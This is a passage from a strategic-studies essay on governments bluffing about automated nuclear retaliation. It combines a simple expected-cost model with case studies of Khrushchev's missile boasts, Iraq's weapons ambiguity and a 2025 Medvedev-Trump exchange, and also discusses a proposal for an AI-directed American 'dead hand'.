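In the basic attack model, an attacker gains 1 if there is no retaliation and loses 20 if there is, so it attacks only when it puts the chance of retaliation below about 4.8 per cent. If it puts the chance of ordinary retaliation, by people, at 5 per cent, it holds back and loses nothing.

Now a crisis begins, and the rival claims to have switched on an automatic system. The adversary thinks there is a 50 per cent chance (b) that the machine exists and is on, and that, if so, there is a 2 per cent chance (f) that it will fire by mistake before the crisis ends. It also thinks that a first strike would disable the machine, leaving a 5 per cent chance (r) of retaliation. The symbols b and r have the same meanings as before.

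If a mistaken launch is as bad as retaliation, waiting costs b × f × 20, which is 0.2. Attacking is better than waiting when:

(1 − r) × 1 − r × 20 > −(b × f × 20)

or, rearranged:

r < (1 + b × f × 20) / 21

The threshold rises to 1.2/21, or 5.7 per cent. The chance of retaliation is still 5 per cent, so attack becomes the better choice. The adversary would still lose 0.05 on average by attacking, and prefers to attack only because it seems to lose 0.2 by waiting. If the machine is fictitious, the adversary would be starting a nuclear war to prevent an accident that could not happen.

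Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Cost of waiting | Attack if retaliation is below | Expected retaliation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.7% | 5% | Attack |
| Belief in the machine is 10%, not 50% | 0.04 | 4.95% | 5% | Wait |
| A mistaken launch costs 4, not 20 | 0.04 | 4.95% | 5% | Wait |
| People would retaliate 10% of the time | 0.2 | 5.7% | 10% | Wait |
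| The strike disables the machine only 90% of the time | 0.2 | 5.7% | 9.3% | Wait |

The last row assumes a 90 per cent chance that the machine would retaliate if it survived the strike. Attacking would then be the better choice only if the adversary were more than 98 per cent sure of disabling the machine. Few generals could be that sure about a system designed to survive such a strike. A bluffing government can also claim that its machine is buried under a mountain and impossible to destroy, because it doesn't have to build what it describes.

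The other assumptions are less reassuring, because they put ordinary retaliation so close to the threshold that attack becomes the better choice once b × f exceeds 0.25 per cent. That change in perceived danger is far too small for the survey experiments on automated threats to have detected reliably. But an adversary this close to attacking might attack for many other reasons, such as a false report that the rival's submarines had returned to port.

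The model also leaves out any way of ending the crisis. A concession that ended it with a loss of less than 0.05 would be better than attacking. The claim might reduce the danger of waiting if the adversary thought that the rival's leaders now trusted their backup and were less likely to fire on a doubtful warning. An article in War on the Rocks makes a related argument that an automatic response makes a rival's intentions clearer and so gives an enemy less incentive to test them. This works only if the enemy knows what would trigger the automatic response. A government loses this advantage if it keeps its fictitious trigger vague to stop an attacker from staying just below it.

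A limited attack on the command system is easier to imagine than an all-out first strike. Planners who took the claim seriously could look for the machine's antennas and cables, or plant malicious software in its computers. Using these preparations would be risky, since a machine that treats lost contact as a sign of attack might launch, but the planners might think they could disable it without triggering a launch. If they tried this and the state was bluffing, officers in the bunker would see their links fail in the middle of a crisis and might conclude that a decapitation strike had begun.

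### A call for an American "dead hand"

The best-known Western proposal to build such a machine is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because new weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to decide. They wrote that a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. In their scheme, the president would approve responses in advance, and AI would then detect the attack, choose a fitting response and direct the launch. They pointed out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, which they saw as an automated dead man's switch.

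Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted the proposal's "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. But Lowther and McGiffin based their argument on warning time, and it would be much the same if Perimeter had never existed. They also listed three alternatives: mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, a policy of pre-emptive attack, and new weapons near an adversary's borders that would cut its warning time too. They wrote that their primary concern was not which option the United States chose.

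They did draw on Russian publicity, citing General Yesin's remark that Perimeter was working and had been improved. They wrongly described him as commander of the Rocket Forces, when he had been chief of their main staff. They also counted Poseidon among the weapons that could defeat the American command system before it responded. A claim about one country's system can therefore help justify a different system in another country, even if nobody sets out to copy the first.

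O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was not new. A glider such as Avangard is slower than a ballistic missile over long distances, so it gives leaders more time, although its target is harder to predict. Poseidon could not reach the American nuclear headquarters in Nebraska and was unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten leaders there. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could, but they had been a danger for decades. These points weaken the case for urgency, though the older threat may still be serious.

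O'Brien's objection about data is stronger. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go, but admitted that nuclear war offers no repeated games to learn from. O'Brien added that a Go program always sees where the pieces are. In a crisis, an adversary would feed false information to American sensors, and fighting might destroy the sensors or the networks behind them. If designers made the machine cautious enough to ignore such disturbances, it might also ignore a real attack. He preferred mobile command posts, sealed instructions on submarines, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight.

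The War Zone reported in early 2020 that the proposal had drawn immediate criticism and that there was no sign the United States was looking to adopt such a trigger. Later American governments have promised human control. This is modest evidence against the fear that claiming automation would set off a race to automate. A country's need for a backup depends on whether its own leaders could survive an attack, and a rival's automatic trigger hardly changes that. Copying a bluff would still be very harmful, because the country that copied it would build a real machine that could misfire.

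Lowther and McGiffin also say that after learning of Perimeter, the United States used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, the system achieved its purpose without a crisis, which would count in favour of automation. But the dates make this doubtful. Blair's newspaper article on Perimeter appeared in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and a former CIA director still seemed unaware of the system in 2009.

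### Trouble for the government that bluffs

A government that falsely claims to have an automated system and already has the detectors, radio links and command missiles can make its claim true much more cheaply than one that has lied about how many missiles it has. But a government that bluffs about automation presumably does so to avoid the risks of a real system, and it can keep bluffing without spending anything. It would be most tempted to automate for real if the enemy seemed not to believe it, which is likely to happen during a crisis. Engineers would then be connecting an untested trigger when false readings were most likely.

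Exposure of a bluff could make a state's later warnings less credible, including true ones. Suppose an adversary sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival is about to use nuclear weapons, and the rival then sends a genuine warning. If the adversary thinks such a warning is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, its estimate rises to 50 per cent. If the rival had recently been caught lying and the ratio were only 1.5, the estimate would rise to 27 per cent. The damage would be smaller if the warning came with evidence that didn't depend on anyone's honesty, such as missile launchers leaving their garages.

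Officers who believe in the machine may also neglect the people and equipment that retaliation really depends on. They might, for example, put off repairing a reserve radio or training a second duty crew. Politicians might take greater risks in a dispute because they assume nobody would dare to attack them. An officer who received a strange launch order might be slower to question it if he thought a machine had already checked for nuclear explosions. A government can prevent this by telling its officers the truth, but each person who knows could reveal the bluff.

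### Khrushchev's missiles, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and a few weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces the American fear of a "missile gap" to these events. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that fear by boasting of missiles he had hardly begun to deploy. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) treats his boasting as an attempt to deceive the West and compares Soviet leaders' threats with what they could have done.

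Khrushchev's remark to Averell Harriman in June 1959 belongs to this campaign. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reproduces the notes of Charles Thayer, who accompanied Harriman. Khrushchev said that Soviet rockets could destroy the American bases around his country, and that if the West started a war, "we may die but the rockets will fly automatically". Schelling's version, in which the rockets fly in response to Western tanks, omits "we may die". Those words make the remark sound like a threat to retaliate after a decapitation strike, so "automatically" probably meant more than "without hesitation" and could have referred to a standing order.

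Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, calls the claim "certainly false at the time" and says that Soviet launch plans were then on paper, in packets for commanders to open in a crisis. This is good evidence against a machine but weaker evidence against standing orders, which could also have been on paper. Beudot also takes the remark as a sign that the leadership wanted automatic retaliation, which is a lot to infer from one heated conversation about Berlin.

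Harriman refused to carry a message to President Eisenhower, but the remark still got out. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* records that he briefed the secretary of state and a Senate committee on 10 July, and that *Life* magazine published his account three days later.

The boasts brought Khrushchev attention and perhaps some respect. The U.S. Department of State's *FRUS, 1958-60* shows that Eisenhower announced an exchange of visits on 3 August, and Khrushchev toured the United States in September. The missiles may have helped bring about the visits, but the two governments also had Berlin to discuss. Khrushchev didn't get what he wanted over Berlin. The day before he met Harriman, the New Zealand newspaper Press (1959) reported that Washington had bluntly rejected the latest Soviet threats over the city.

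American intelligence was uncertain enough for the bluff to work for a while. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA expected in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, though the agency later lowered its projections. Under the most threatening of several possible Soviet programmes considered in a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the U.S. Department of State, a first salvo could severely damage most American bomber bases by about mid-1961. The episode comes closest to the extended model here, because the estimate gave American planners a date after which waiting might be more dangerous. The United States did not attack, but it had reasons for caution unrelated to the false claims, including real Soviet bombers and shorter-range missiles.

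The United States built missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and narrowly won the election. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that photographs from the first successful CORONA spy satellite began to reduce the uncertainty that August, but that definitive proof came only in late 1961. In September 1961, estimates in U.S. Department of State records still ranged from "a few" Soviet launchers to 125. A revised *National Intelligence Estimate* then put the number at 10 to 25. It also confirmed the earlier figures for medium-range missiles, so Khrushchev's claim to Harriman that he could destroy Bonn, Paris and London was better founded than his threats against America.

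The American build-up continued after its main justification, the missile gap, had gone. An unsourced history on the website Weapons and Warfare says that Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the planned force rested on an exaggerated estimate and might provoke a Soviet build-up. Officials nonetheless settled on 1,200 long-range missiles at a meeting in November. In October, the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, had told the public that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver in a first strike. Bird describes the gap as a myth in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain: Resolving the Missile Gap with Technology*, a volume from a CIA symposium.

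The Soviet Union eventually built the missiles. It had an estimated 105 to 120 launchers in operation in October 1963, according to U.S. Department of State records, and 1,527 in October 1972, according to a CIA document on the website The Black Vault. The exposure of Khrushchev's bluff explains at most part of this buildup. Construction of all 18 missile complexes that the Americans had identified by 1963 began before December 1961, and planning must have started earlier, so most of that first wave was probably under way before Gilpatric spoke. The later expansion had other causes, including the size of the American force, which was partly a result of the bluff.

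Khrushchev also made plans around missiles he didn't yet have. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 432d Meeting of the National Security Council* records that in January 1960 he announced a cut in the army and navy to 2,423,000 men and said that rockets were replacing the air force. Unlike officers misled by a fiction, he knew the true number of rockets. He may have expected the missiles to arrive soon, or wanted to save money. But he might have found it harder to justify the cuts so early if he had talked less about rockets.

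The Cuban missile crisis is often explained partly as a Soviet attempt to make up for the shortage of long-range missiles that Washington had exposed, since shorter-range missiles in Cuba could reach the United States. If that is right, the bluff contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Khrushchev had boasted about missiles he didn't have, but he hid the ones he sent to Cuba. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes elaborate efforts to conceal the deployment from the start. When American aircraft photographed the missiles, Kennedy took them very seriously despite the earlier exaggerations. O'Brien recounts that the CIA also had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but didn't connect them until January 1963. American commanders had meanwhile been planning to bomb and invade the island.

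Khrushchev's missile bluff is most relevant here as a warning about arms races, although the pressure to match a claimed automatic trigger would be weaker. A government that believes its rival has many more missiles has a direct reason to build more, because its own may not survive an attack. An automatic trigger doesn't threaten anyone's missiles. Satellites ended Khrushchev's bluff within about four years, but they couldn't expose a false claim of automation, which might last much longer. For the same reason, a government that wanted to withdraw the claim in a crisis would have trouble proving that it had been false.

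### Saddam Hussein's missing weapons

Iraq faced that problem in 2002. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and its longer-range missiles. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had, and later it could not fully document the destruction. It obstructed inspections for years, and the inspectors left in December 1998. Many foreign governments concluded that it was still hiding weapons.

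Saddam Hussein was ambiguous about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but he was not bluffing in the strict sense, because his government denied having them. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. The inspectors returned in November 2002, and the next month Iraq declared that it had no such weapons, but the US government didn't believe the declaration. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no significant stockpiles.

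This is the historical case closest to the early-strike route. American leaders argued that waiting was too dangerous, but the danger they described didn't exist. Saddam's ambiguity about his weapons may also have deterred Iran, as he wanted, though nobody knows whether Iran would have attacked otherwise. He needed Iran to suspect that he had the weapons and the United States to be sure that he didn't. A government that falsely claimed to have an automatic system would face the same conflict if it had to frighten one rival and calm another.

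But the invasion is a poor guide to what would happen to a nuclear-armed state. Iraq could not have done much damage to the American mainland even if the intelligence had been right, so the United States risked far less than the attacker in the model does. Some American officials had also wanted to remove Saddam for years, and historians still argue about how much the supposed weapons mattered. The case is most relevant to a country with a handful of nuclear missiles that an attacker thinks it can destroy, though even then one surviving missile could kill more people than the whole Iraq war did.

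The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, found that some Iraqi officers had been counting on them. These officers were surprised when Saddam told them shortly before the war that they would have to fight without such weapons, and morale fell. Officers who had relied on a fictitious launch system would be in the same position if their leader told them the truth in a crisis. If he didn't, they would be less prepared to retaliate themselves.

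### Medvedev, Trump and the submarines

In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, was trading insults online with Donald Trump over the war in Ukraine. Trump had given Russia ten days to agree to a ceasefire. Medvedev called this a game of ultimatums and a step towards war, and Trump told him to "watch his words". On 31 July Medvedev replied on Telegram by referring to the Dead Hand.

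Translations of Medvedev's post differ. TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of ‘walking dead’* (2025) has him advising Trump to remember his favourite zombie films and how dangerous a "dead hand" can be, "even one that doesn't exist in nature". He added a laughing emoji. *Medvedev reminds Trump of Russia’s Doomsday nuclear strike capabilities* (Osborn, 2025), a Reuters report, translates the phrase as "the fabled 'Dead Hand'" and explains that it refers to a semi-automated system. A fabled system may well be real, but the TASS version, taken literally, says there is no such system. Medvedev was obviously hinting at Perimeter, but he didn't say whether a person or a machine would launch the missiles. The post was a threat in the form of a joke, and too vague to count as a bluff about automation.

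The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than foolish words. Cyprus Mail's *Trump orders nuclear submarines moved near Russia* (2025), another Reuters report, says that before the announcement American officials had not considered Medvedev's comments a serious threat. If Trump shared their view, he reacted to a threat he mostly didn't believe. The same "just in case" reasoning appears in the extended model, where a small chance of a terrible outcome is enough to justify acting.

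Trump explained his reaction by citing the word "nuclear" rather than any automated system. "He was talking about nuclear," he said of Medvedev, according to the Associated Press. Two months later, Trump (2025), in *Remarks to the Department of War in Quantico, Virginia*, told officers that he had moved "a submarine or two" because people could not be allowed to throw that word around. The sentence TASS quoted doesn't contain the word. Medvedev had also annoyed Trump earlier in the summer by talking about nuclear warheads for Iran, so Trump may have been reacting to the whole quarrel. An ordinary nuclear threat might have had the same effect, so the exchange is weak evidence about how leaders respond to automation.

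It isn't clear that anything moved. Trump didn't say whether he meant submarines that carry nuclear weapons or only ones with nuclear engines.

| Source | Which submarines? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Cancian | Almost certainly attack submarines without nuclear weapons | Boats already at sea moved within their region |
| Lavikainen | Probably submarines with nuclear missiles | Some improvement in readiness |
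| Kristensen | Submarines with nuclear missiles | Nothing necessary, since they can always reach Russia |
| Williams | Nobody can confirm | Perhaps nothing |

Park and the retired Marine colonel Mark Cancian argue in *Trump Moves “Nuclear” Subs* that missile submarines had no reason to move because their missiles can reach Russia from anywhere in the Atlantic. Moving a "nuclear" submarine was probably the least provocative step that still made a point. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thinks the message was calculated and that Trump's advisers helped write it, and notes that launching from close by reduces an enemy's warning time. If missile submarines did move closer in response to Medvedev's joke, Russian leaders had slightly less time to judge a warning and more reason to send Perimeter's preliminary command on doubtful evidence.

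Heather Williams, in CSIS's *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean*, calls the exchange cheap talk, aimed largely at domestic audiences. She also warns that vague messages on social media are more dangerous in a real crisis, when time is short and neither side trusts the other. Kristensen worried about a "commitment trap", in which Trump would create the expectation that he might use nuclear weapons if tensions grew. Both dangers would exist without any claim of automation, but such a claim would give each side something more to misunderstand.

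Russia's official response was mild. Shelton (2025), in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, quotes the Kremlin spokesman urging everyone to be very careful with nuclear rhetoric and remarking that American submarines are always on alert. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Did Donald Trump's New Nuclear Threats Alarm Vladimir Putin?* (2025) thought Russia was quiet because it understood that the submarine move was serious. It could equally have been quiet because it considered the move unimportant. The United States couldn't tell from the reply whether Russia had believed the signal, which is true of most nuclear signals.

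Medvedev has kept making threats. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he wrote in a law journal that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia was considering a nuclear strike. The previous week, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had signed a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) adds that Medvedev said Russia sometimes has an "obligation" to use nuclear weapons, though Putin would weigh the consequences first. Threats this frequent carry little information, so Medvedev would be a poor choice to deliver a true warning that the Kremlin needed Washington to believe.
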